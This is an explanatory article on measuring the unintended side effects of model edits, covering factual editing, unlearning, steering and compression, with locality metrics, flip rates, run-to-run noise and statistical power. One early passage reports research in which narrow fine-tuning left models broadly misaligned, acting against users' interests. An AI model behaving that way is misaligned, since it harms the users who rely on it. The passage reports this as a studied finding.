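# Detecting the side effects of model edits across all the inputs a model receives

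## Model edits and the usual check for side effects

A model edit is a deliberate change to a trained AI model that should alter one thing and leave the rest alone. An editor may want to correct a fact, remove a memorized passage, or make the model cheaper to run. A side effect is a change in the model's behaviour on inputs that the editor did not mean to affect. A model in public use receives requests in many languages and on almost any subject, but its editors can test only a small number of inputs before release.

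Most research on edits concerns language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes such a model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. To produce an answer, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the answer's earlier tokens.

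Each answer is therefore only one sample of what the model might say. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question 2 percent of the time, most trials of that question will look fine. A difference between one answer from before an edit and one from after may also be due to chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

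### Kinds of edit

People edit models mainly because retraining costs too much. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, is cheaper than starting again, but the survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the traditional remedies that are either expensive or harmful to overall performance. Privacy law is another reason. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them.

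A factual edit replaces one stored association with another. For example, GPT models complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method built by Meng and colleagues, can change the answer to "Paris". ROME treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a lookup table, in which a key vector k represents the subject and a value vector v represents what the layer outputs about it. The method first searches for a v that makes the new answer likely. It then computes a new matrix W′ that satisfies W′k = v exactly while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible, using statistics of those keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. On average, this protects other associations within that layer, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the model's final answers.

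In the same work, Meng and colleagues inserted the falsehood that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. When they used two rival methods to ROME, the edited model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist, which is a clear side effect. When they used ROME, the model still placed Millikan in astronomy, the same mistake it made before the edit.

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data. TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, contains twenty questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it behave as if it had never seen the ones about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The questions about those authors form the forget set. The retain set holds the questions about the other authors, which the model should still answer correctly. In the wider literature on model edits,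 a retain set is any fixed set of inputs used to check whether an edit has preserved the model's other behaviour.

In narrow fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a single topic or task. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), one model learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents, and others learned to give risky financial advice. The financial training also made those models broadly misaligned, meaning that they acted against their users' interests on other subjects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites two similar results by Betley and colleagues. Training on insecure code produced broad misalignment on prompts unrelated to coding, and training on outdated bird names produced behaviour reminiscent of the nineteenth century.

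Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) studies a steering method called Contrastive Activation Addition. The editor collects prompts that each have two answers, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that doesn't. They then average the differences between the activations for the two answers to get a direction, and add a multiple of that direction to the activations during generation. The multiplier sets the strength and sign of the effect. Anthropic's public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, showed how widely one change to the activations can affect replies. Anthropic turned up the model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and most replies began to mention the bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

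Compression makes a model smaller or faster, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. It is not meant to change the model's outputs, so any change in them is a side effect.

### The standard scorecard

Researchers have settled on three measures for factual edits, which Hsueh and colleagues define formally. Reliability is the share of edited questions to which the edited model gives the new answer. Generalization is the same share for related inputs, usually paraphrases. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which an edit to "What programming language was used to write OpenCV?" should carry over to "What is the language of OpenCV?" Locality, or specificity, is the degree to which the edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, usually measured as the fraction of unrelated test inputs on which the edited model's answer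 matches the original model's.

Datasets differ in the unrelated inputs they use to check for side effects. Each record in zsRE, a common dataset, includes one unrelated fact, which can be about anything. Meng and colleagues found the resulting score too insensitive to show damage. Their own dataset, CounterFact, has 21,919 false facts to insert, each with ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. If the edit made a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, for example, these prompts would be about other things in Seattle.

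Researchers later added general benchmarks, such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to check whether edits damaged a model's general abilities. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most of the methods they tried kept these abilities intact for a few dozen successive edits at most. After 10,000 edits, the models returned empty strings or random characters.

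*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports all four measures for 3,000 CounterFact edits made with several methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Capability here is the average score on five general benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100.00 | 62.11 |
| ROME | 15.42 | 3.73 | 1.00 | 17.52 |
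| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 |
| UltraEdit | 35.85 | 18.80 | 6.38 | 60.80 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |

LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method, installs nearly every new fact but damages almost every neighbouring one. KLOD adds a penalty for shifting the probabilities of tokens other than the new answer, yet it still loses more than half of the neighbouring predictions. UltraEdit's capability score falls by little more than one point while its locality falls to 6 percent, so an editor who ran only the general benchmarks would have seen almost no side effects. Jeong and colleagues also report a plain average of the four columns, which hides LocFT-BF's damage to neighbouring facts by giving it a score of 49.85.

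Checks on other kinds of edit follow the same pattern. TOFU tests models on questions progressively further from the forgotten material, starting with the retain set, then real authors, then general facts about the world. These sets are small, with 400, 100 and 117 questions respectively, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). Evaluations of steering usually rely on a few metrics that researchers pick by hand, according to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). That paper instead measured how steering affected 67 behaviours in three models. It found that side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A.

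### A current protocol: Output Vector Editing

In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) check for side effects more carefully than most. Their edits stop a model from reproducing a particular passage of its training text. Each neuron in the layers they edit adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the model's running computation. The method rewrites that vector to lower the score of a chosen token in the passage, while penalizing changes to the scores of all other tokens. The main configuration makes at most five of these updates per passage. Hakimi and colleagues applied it to 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduces, restoring the original weights after each passage, and looked for side effects at three levels.

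The nearest level uses same-target controls, which are other sentences whose correct next token is one that the edits target. The test counts only sentences on which the original model predicted that token correctly, and damage is the share of these predictions that become wrong. There were 35,065 such controls across 632 of the passages. At the next level, the researchers took 20 random contexts per passage and compared the full next-token distributions of the original and edited models using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. They ran the broadest level for 100 of the edits, using 100 Wikipedia texts and 200 questions from each of three task benchmarks.

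The results differed sharply across levels. The main configuration damaged 19.31 percent of same-target predictions, against 4.06 percent for REVS, the closest earlier method. But the divergence on random contexts was tiny, and average accuracy on each task benchmark changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, or less than one question out of 200. With a budget of twenty updates, same-target damage rose to 53.34 percent, while the task scores still changed by less than 0.6 points.

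The effects of edits also accumulate. In a separate experiment, Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 edits in succession without restoring the weights, in three different orders. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, started at 16.59. It rose by 1.51 in one order and by 107.65 in another, although the edits addressed the same passages. The researchers write that their locality tests "cannot establish that an edit is local in general", partly because the panels are small and fixed.

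### Statistical terms

How much a small panel can establish is a statistical question. A random sample is a set of inputs drawn by chance from a larger population, with known probabilities, so results on the sample support conclusions about the population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. This is an assumption, since most benchmark makers did not draw their questions from any such population.

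A second random sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), so a model that gets 80 percent of 200 questions right has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from roughly 74.5 to 85.5 percent. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true population score. Grouped questions, such as TOFU's twenty per author, provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

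Miller recommends comparing an original model with an edited one by giving both the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, the edited model gets 6 wrong that the original got right, and 2 right that the original got wrong. Its score falls by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95 percent interval from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. Treating the two scores as separate samples would raise the standard error to about 4.1 points.

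The null hypothesis is the default claim that a test can reject, in this case that the edit did not change accuracy in the population. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, and researchers commonly set it at 5 percent. In the example, the interval includes zero, so a test at that level does not reject the null hypothesis. But the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly 5 points.

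Power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size. If the true loss were 2 points, and the two models differed in correctness on 4 percent of questions as above, the test would have a power of only about 30 percent. Using 800 questions would raise it to about 80 percent. When a test with low power finds no change, that is only weak evidence that the edit caused none.

Raj builds this uncertainty into the check. A steering strength passes only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy stays above a limit on each of three benchmarks. This limit is a tolerance, the amount of change that an editor declares acceptable in advance, and Raj used losses of 1, 3 and 5 points. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on fresh questions. Only 37.5 percent of the settings both kept their effect on the target behaviour and stayed within the limit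 at 1 point, compared with 72.7 percent at 3 points.

### The inference from a clean scorecard

When editors report that an edit passed its locality test and left the benchmarks where they were, readers usually conclude that it did no serious harm elsewhere. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The retain set represents the inputs that matter.
2. The measure would register a harmful change on those inputs.
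3. The sample is large enough for a serious change to show.

Therefore, the edit has no serious side effects.

The first premise is that results on a fixed list of questions carry over to everything users will ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the news site Executive Gov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar ones. Even generalized accuracy may miss damage in languages or specialist domains that the benchmark never samples, because it covers only similar questions. Raj's results show that the premise can fail in practice, since steering settings that satisfied the limits on all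 three protected benchmarks could still degrade abilities that those benchmarks don't test.

The second premise can fail even on the right inputs. For instance, a locality score that compares only the top answer does not detect a rise in the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1 to 5 percent. The third premise depends on the number of test questions. TOFU has 117 questions about world facts, and if they are treated as independent, the confidence interval around a score of 80 percent extends about 7 points in each direction.

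Adding more questions of the same kind helps only with the third premise. If a retain set contains no Swahili, making it a hundred times larger with similar questions gives a very precise estimate of the edit's effect on the kinds of text it covers, but still doesn't measure the effect on Swahili.

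## What counts as a side effect, and how to measure one

A check for side effects starts with a single input. The editor gives the same query to the original model and the edited model and compares how they behave. Since one answer is only a single sample, the comparison has to cover the probabilities of all the answers a model might give. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, express this as

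d(f(q), f*(q))

where f(q) is the original model's output distribution on the query q, f*(q) is the edited model's, and d is some measure of the distance between them. If the editor did not mean to change the model's behaviour on q, and the distance is larger than ordinary noise would produce, the edit has had a side effect on q. The definition makes no reference to a correct answer.

A common choice for d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the original distribution, Q is the edited one and the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Suppose a model asked where someone works answers "MIT" 90 percent of the time and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" 10 percent of the time before an edit, and 60 and 40 percent after it. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Swapping P and Q gives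 0.31, so a report should state the direction. Total variation distance is simpler and is the same in both directions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here 0.30. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models that choose among fixed options, uses it to detect shifts too small to change the model's top choice.

Neither measure reflects how harmful a change is. If an edit raises the probability of a dangerous answer from 0.1 to 5 percent, the KL divergence is about 0.05, roughly a fifth of the figure for the harmless respelling of MIT. An editor can use a distance to detect that behaviour changed, but someone still has to look at what the change was.

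### Changes that ought to follow from an edit

Some changes beyond the edited fact are correct. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change its answers about his league and the country where he lives. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) call these implied changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

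Four of the criteria concern answers that should change:

- Logical generalization: the new sibling should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should include the new sibling's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include the new one.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".

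The other two criteria, preservation and relation specificity, concern answers that should stay the same. Preservation requires that Tyka Nelson still be Prince's sibling, and relation specificity requires that his mother still be the same person. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still uses these criteria but groups some of them differently.

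After an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, forgetting who his mother is counts as a side effect, but failing to name the sibling's profession means the edit is incomplete. To separate the two, Cohen and colleagues tested only successful edits and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. On GPT-2, accuracy on relation specificity, which covers facts about the edited subject that the edit should leave unchanged, averaged between 34 and 39 percent for the three editing methods. The edited models therefore typically lost more than 60 percent of the tested facts.

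The term itself can mislead. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses "ripple effects" for unintended changes to other facts, which is nearly the opposite sense.

It is often unclear what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of teaching a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and the edit doesn't determine how probable it should now be that Obama is American. A model that learns that an animal is a vertebrate should also revise its estimate of whether the animal is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Cohen and colleagues admit a related gap in their benchmark. Changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but they know of no automatic way to separate all the facts an edit should affect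 from those it shouldn't.

In an artificial setting, Hase and colleagues calculated exactly what a language model's probabilities should be after an edit. They trained the model from scratch on sentences generated from the database Wikidata, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to obtain the correct probabilities. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. No such calculation is available for a model trained on the open web, so its editors have to use judgement. The most workable approach is to write down, before making the edit, which answers must change, which must stay the same and which are open, meaning they may do either. Changes in the open group are worth reporting, but counting them as damage would be arbitrary.

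Another hard case is an answer that was wrong before the edit and right afterwards. Suppose an edit about football also corrects the date a model gives for a treaty. This change is welcome, but it meets the definition of a side effect. It should still count as one, because the edit contained no information about treaties, and whatever corrected this date could have made other dates wrong.

### Failed edits and changes of wording

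An edit that fails can look like an edit with no side effects. If the edit does nothing, d is zero on every input. Liu and colleagues compared ten editing methods by making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A method called WISE left the model's most likely next token unchanged on 97.7 percent of unrelated queries, the best result of the ten. But the edited model gave the new answer on only 18.0 percent of the edited facts, compared with 7.6 percent for the unedited model. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once, installed 97.4 percent of the facts and left 76.8 percent of the unrelated predictions unchanged. Locality scores are therefore hard to interpret without reliability scores.

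A harmless change of wording, by contrast, makes d large when nothing important has changed. To avoid this, we can group outputs by meaning, so that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" count as the same answer, and then compare the probabilities of the groups. The grouping is usually done by a grader, which is a program, a model or a person that labels each output, for example as right or wrong. Which outputs belong together depends on how they will be used, since software that expects the string "MIT" may break if it gets the full name, while a human reader won't mind.

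Graders also introduce errors. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, took one fixed model's answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems and changed only the filter that extracts the final number, which moved the reported accuracy from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. An edit that slightly alters how a model formats its answers could produce a similar jump, so a sudden change in score is a reason to read the model's raw answers.

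### Comparing with an answer key

Locality is defined against the original model, but Liu and colleagues point out that most evaluations of factual edits use an answer key instead. They describe three metrics that do this. Strict match is the share of queries on which the model produces exactly the reference answer. Token accuracy is the share of tokens in the reference answer that the model ranks first when given the query and the preceding reference tokens. Contrastive accuracy is the share of queries on which the model assigns a higher probability to the reference answer than to the false answer that the edit inserted elsewhere.

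Liu and colleagues raise three objections:

1. The answer key may not describe the original model's behaviour. The model may never have known the fact, or may express it in other words.
2. Token accuracy and contrastive accuracy partly measure fluency. After "Massachusetts", a model is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.
3. Every query counts as simply right or wrong, so a gradual shift in probabilities stays invisible until it crosses a threshold.

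To see how often these problems occur, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any edit, 2,000 queries from the part of the zsRE dataset used to test locality. GPT-5-nano judged that only 33 percent of the responses agreed with the answer key. Even on the queries where the responses agreed, strict match was 0.5 percent. Token accuracy is supposed to track whether the model has the right knowledge, but it was only 3 points higher on those queries (40.6 percent) than on the rest (37.6 percent).

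Liu and colleagues propose comparing the original and edited models. Their baseline is the KL divergence between the two models' predicted distributions for the first token of the answer. They also propose a measure that is easier to interpret, the overlap between support sets, which is the fraction of the k most probable tokens before the edit that are still among the k most probable after it. If 7 of the top 10 tokens are the same, the overlap is 70 percent.

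They tested the metrics by making 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and varying λ, the weight of a penalty that discourages changes to other associations. A weaker penalty should let the edits do more damage. The results below are percentages, except for the divergence.

| Penalty weight λ | Strict match | Contrastive accuracy | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
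| No edit | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| 15,000 | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

At the weakest penalty, the model's top prediction had changed on about a quarter of the unrelated queries, while contrastive accuracy was only 2.2 points below its starting value. Strict match was higher after every edit than before. The discrepancy was larger on zsRE, where a method called AdaEdit raised strict match from 0.2 to 10.0 percent, the best score of the ten methods, while top-1 overlap fell to 13.8 percent. One likely explanation is that the edits taught the model the dataset's terse style of answering, which improves scores against an answer key but counts as a large change in a before-and-after comparison.

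The answer-key metrics also ranked the ten methods inconsistently across the two datasets. Liu and colleagues compared each metric's two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ averaged 0.10 for the answer-key metrics and 0.82 for the direct comparisons.

Liu and colleagues make a stronger case against answer keys than for any particular replacement, because the new metrics have weaknesses too. The metrics compare only the first token of the answer, so they miss later changes and penalize a harmless switch from "MIT" to "Massachusetts". Overlap also ignores probabilities within the support set. If the two leading tokens go from 90 and 10 percent to 60 and 40, the top-2 overlap is still 100 percent. The test also partly favours these metrics because they measure drift from the original model, which the penalty limits. Liu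 and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty's strength does not fully determine how much unrelated behaviour survives.

### How net accuracy hides change

A benchmark score is an average, so gains and losses cancel. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, an edit turns 60 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, although the edit changed whether the model was right on 115 questions, or 11.5 percent.

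Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, named these changes flips. They compared six ways of storing a model's numbers in fewer bits across seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would have raised the figures for multiple-choice tasks by 20 to 40 percent. On MMLU, ranking the compressed models by flip rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.981. The flip rate is also much easier to explain to users.

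The balance between the flips is surprising, because a random disturbance can spoil a right answer in more ways than it can fix a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A smaller margin is easier to overturn, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. One 4-bit version changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

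Singh later found the same pattern on a larger scale, in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on some task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but a median of 12.0 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17 percent of answers went from right to wrong and the same share went from wrong to right. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely on such small tests.

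The most recent follow-up, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), studied two models that choose from fixed options, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original. However, it got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong.

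In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) dispute that flips matter and recommend testing only whether losses outnumber gains. They tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stored in an 8-bit format called FP8. It flipped 8.7 percent of verdicts but was very slightly more accurate than the original, so they would treat an alarm about this model as a false positive.

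That is the right test for whether a model has become worse at a benchmark, but a side effect is any unintended change. A user who now gets a wrong answer isn't helped when someone else gets a better one, and gains and losses may not balance on other inputs. Dutta and colleagues argue that compressed models need to be evaluated with distance metrics, such as flips and KL divergence, as well as capability metrics, such as accuracy, because a compressed model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for the original. The same reasoning applies to any other edit, since the edited model is supposed to behave like the original on unrelated inputs.

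### The original model's disagreement with itself

Kübler and colleagues' second objection, which is harder to answer, is that verdicts flip even when nobody has edited the model. When they ran the same command twice on 25,282 benchmark questions, 1.3 percent of the verdicts changed. Using a different type of processor, fewer processors or different software changed between 2.4 and 2.8 percent. These changes occurred at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token and should in theory produce the same output every time.

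The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions depends on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

An editor therefore has to measure how often the original model's answers to the same input differ between runs before attributing any difference to the edit. By this standard, the FP8 model did change, since its flip rate was more than three times the highest rate that Kübler and colleagues saw without compression.

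Blagojevich and Sunderland made this comparison systematically on 2,400 decisions. Restarting the server, switching software or changing how the server groups requests altered between 0 and 0.92 percent of decisions, while compression altered between 0.88 and 5.79 percent. The effects of 4-bit compression were clearly larger than the noise from those server and software changes, but some 8-bit effects were not. One 8-bit version of the larger model changed 25 decisions, and restarting the server for a 4-bit version changed 22.

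The amount of noise depends heavily on the set-up. One of the programs that Blagojevich and Sunderland used gave identical results after every restart. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same models disagreed on 5.4 percent of graded answers. The rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 10.9 percent, and a change of configuration between the runs accounts for some of the disagreement. An editor therefore can't safely use a noise estimate from someone else's system, and a single pair of runs on their own system gives only a rough estimate.

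Sampling at a higher temperature adds far more noise. When Kübler and colleagues raised the temperature to just 0.3, about 20 percent of verdicts on a harder version of MMLU flipped from one run to the next.

The edited model's disagreement with itself matters too, because comparing only the original model's disagreement with itself and the disagreement between the two models can miss a change. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly with probability p and the edited model with probability p*. Two independent answers from the original model disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and an answer from the original disagrees with one from the edited model with probability p(1 − p*) + p*(1 − p). If p is 0.5 and p* is 0.9, both rates are 0.5. An editor who compared only these rates would conclude that the edit had done nothing, although it raised the chance of a correct answer by 40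 percentage points.

The solution is to subtract the average of the two models' self-disagreement rates from the rate at which they disagree with each other. The edited model's self-disagreement rate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average is 0.34 and the excess is 0.16. The excess always equals (p − p*)², which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. Some two-sample tests apply the same subtraction to whole output distributions instead of single verdicts.

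### Choosing the reference model

So far the original model has been the standard of comparison. This is the natural choice for most edits because users already know the original, and the editor already has it and can run it on any input.

Unlearning is different because the original model contains the influence that the editor wants to remove. Suppose a hospital withdraws a set of patient records that were the only source of some of what the model knows about a rare disease. A model retrained from scratch on the remaining data would be worse at questions about that disease, so the same loss after unlearning is a consequence of deleting the records. Comparing the unlearned model with the original would make that loss look like damage done by the unlearning method.

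Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, use the retrained model as their reference for this reason. They reserve the term "collateral forgetting" for losses on other examples that retraining would have avoided. In one experiment, they made an image classifier forget the handwritten digit 9 and compared its accuracy on the other digits with that of a classifier retrained without 9s, so any difference came from the unlearning method and not from the missing data.

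Retraining a large language model for every deletion is too expensive, but retraining is feasible in small experiments. In TOFU, the model learns about fictitious authors only through fine-tuning, so researchers can repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set.

Matching a retrained model may also be impossible in principle for unlearning methods that use only the data to be forgotten. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets, changing only when the dataset to be forgotten came in the sequence, and then applied identical unlearning procedures. The resulting models behaved differently; for example, the loss of accuracy on GSM8K varied by more than 20 percent depending on the order. The paper also proves that, for a simplified linear model, the predictions of two models trained in different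 orders move apart exponentially as unlearning continues, so eventually they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

This shows that such methods can't guarantee a match with retraining unless they take the training history into account. It is a weaker argument against using the retrained model as a reference, because Yu and colleagues assume a single retrained target. An editor who knew the original training order could retrain in that order and get a separate target for each history. Their results do suggest that a retrained reference is itself noisy, since retraining in a different order may produce a different model. An editor would need several retrained models to measure how much they differ.

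Where resources allow, an unlearning report can compare the edited model with both a retrained model and the original. Comparing it with the retrained model shows whether the method did more damage than the deletion required, and comparing it with the original shows what users will notice, including losses that no method could have avoided.

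## Where side effects fall and why small retain sets miss them

An accuracy score over many kinds of input is a weighted average. If group g makes up a share w_g of the inputs, and an edit changes accuracy on that group by Δ_g, the overall score changes by Σ w_g Δ_g. The same small fall in the overall score can therefore come from a slight loss in every group or a severe loss in one small group. Researchers have documented broad declines across most inputs, damage to material close to the edit target, and isolated damage far from it, and a single edit can produce all three.

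### Broad decline

Broad decline is the easiest pattern to find, because almost any set of questions will show it. Early studies of factual editing mostly found this pattern. For example, Li, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that long sequences of edits ruin a model's general abilities. In Jeong and colleagues' tests, newer editors such as UltraEdit and KLOD largely avoided broad decline, even after 3,000 edits.

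Heavy compression also causes a broad decline in accuracy. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) stored each weight of two small models in 3 bits instead of 16. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 64.7 to 41.8 percent in English, from 52.1 to 30.7 percent in Japanese and from 50.0 to 28.1 percent in Korean.

An editor can still overlook a broad decline by testing with the wrong kind of question, because a model may keep picking the right multiple-choice options after its written answers get worse. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) tested four unlearning methods on 7-billion-parameter models. One of them, LLMU, lowers the probability of harmful answers and trains the model to give irrelevant replies to harmful questions. It reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU by only 2.3 percentage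 points, but the score on MT-Bench, where a language model marks written answers out of 10, dropped from 6.7 to 5.1.

### Damage near the edit target

General abilities can survive an edit that ruins the surrounding facts, as they did when Jeong and colleagues tested UltraEdit. Ko and colleagues found a similar contrast in unlearning. They took keywords from the harmful texts in the forget set, had a language model write harmless questions around them, and discarded any question that the forget set could help to answer. A grader then scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible reply. None of the original models' answers scored 1. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's activations on the forget set, 45.7 percent of answers scored 1, although MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. For example, the model could no longer explain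 coherently how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine. Across the four unlearning methods tested, the share of answers scoring 1 ranged from 31.7 to 75.2 percent.

Sometimes the forget set itself contains facts that the model should keep. Suppose a newspaper wants a model to forget its article about an earthquake that Wikipedia also describes. The model should lose the article's wording and exclusive details but keep the facts that Wikipedia supports. DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), tests this with five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty of the professors appear in every document, described in a different style each time, and each document also describes 12 professors of its own. The model has to forget one document. Jeung and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods. Most could remove the document's wording, but the methods often failed to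 erase its unique knowledge without damaging the shared facts. Most benchmarks use retain sets that share no facts with the forget set, so they can't show this damage.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* how much an evaluation's result depends on its choice of questions. They made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the 1986 Challenger disaster and scored the results with two evaluations. The older one measures retention on the same questions that the unlearning method trains on. Their own evaluation, SUITE, uses new questions on topics increasingly distant from the disaster, starting with other facts about the same space shuttle. It also includes questions that share only a sentence pattern with the forget set, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or only a word, such as the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep.

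The first row of the table gives the percentage of target facts that each model still revealed, and the other rows give the percentage of questions it answered correctly. GradDiff makes the forgotten answers less likely while training normally on the retain set. NPO treats the forgotten answers as undesirable responses in preference training. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, trains the model to refuse.

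| Questions | Original | GradDiff | NPO | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation: target facts | 92.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Older evaluation: related topics, seen in training | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 24.1 |
| SUITE: other facts about the shuttle | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| SUITE: related topics, fresh questions | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 32.0 |
| SUITE: more distant topics | 47.6 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
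| SUITE: same sentence pattern | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| SUITE: shared word | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 70.0 |
| SUITE: general knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 |

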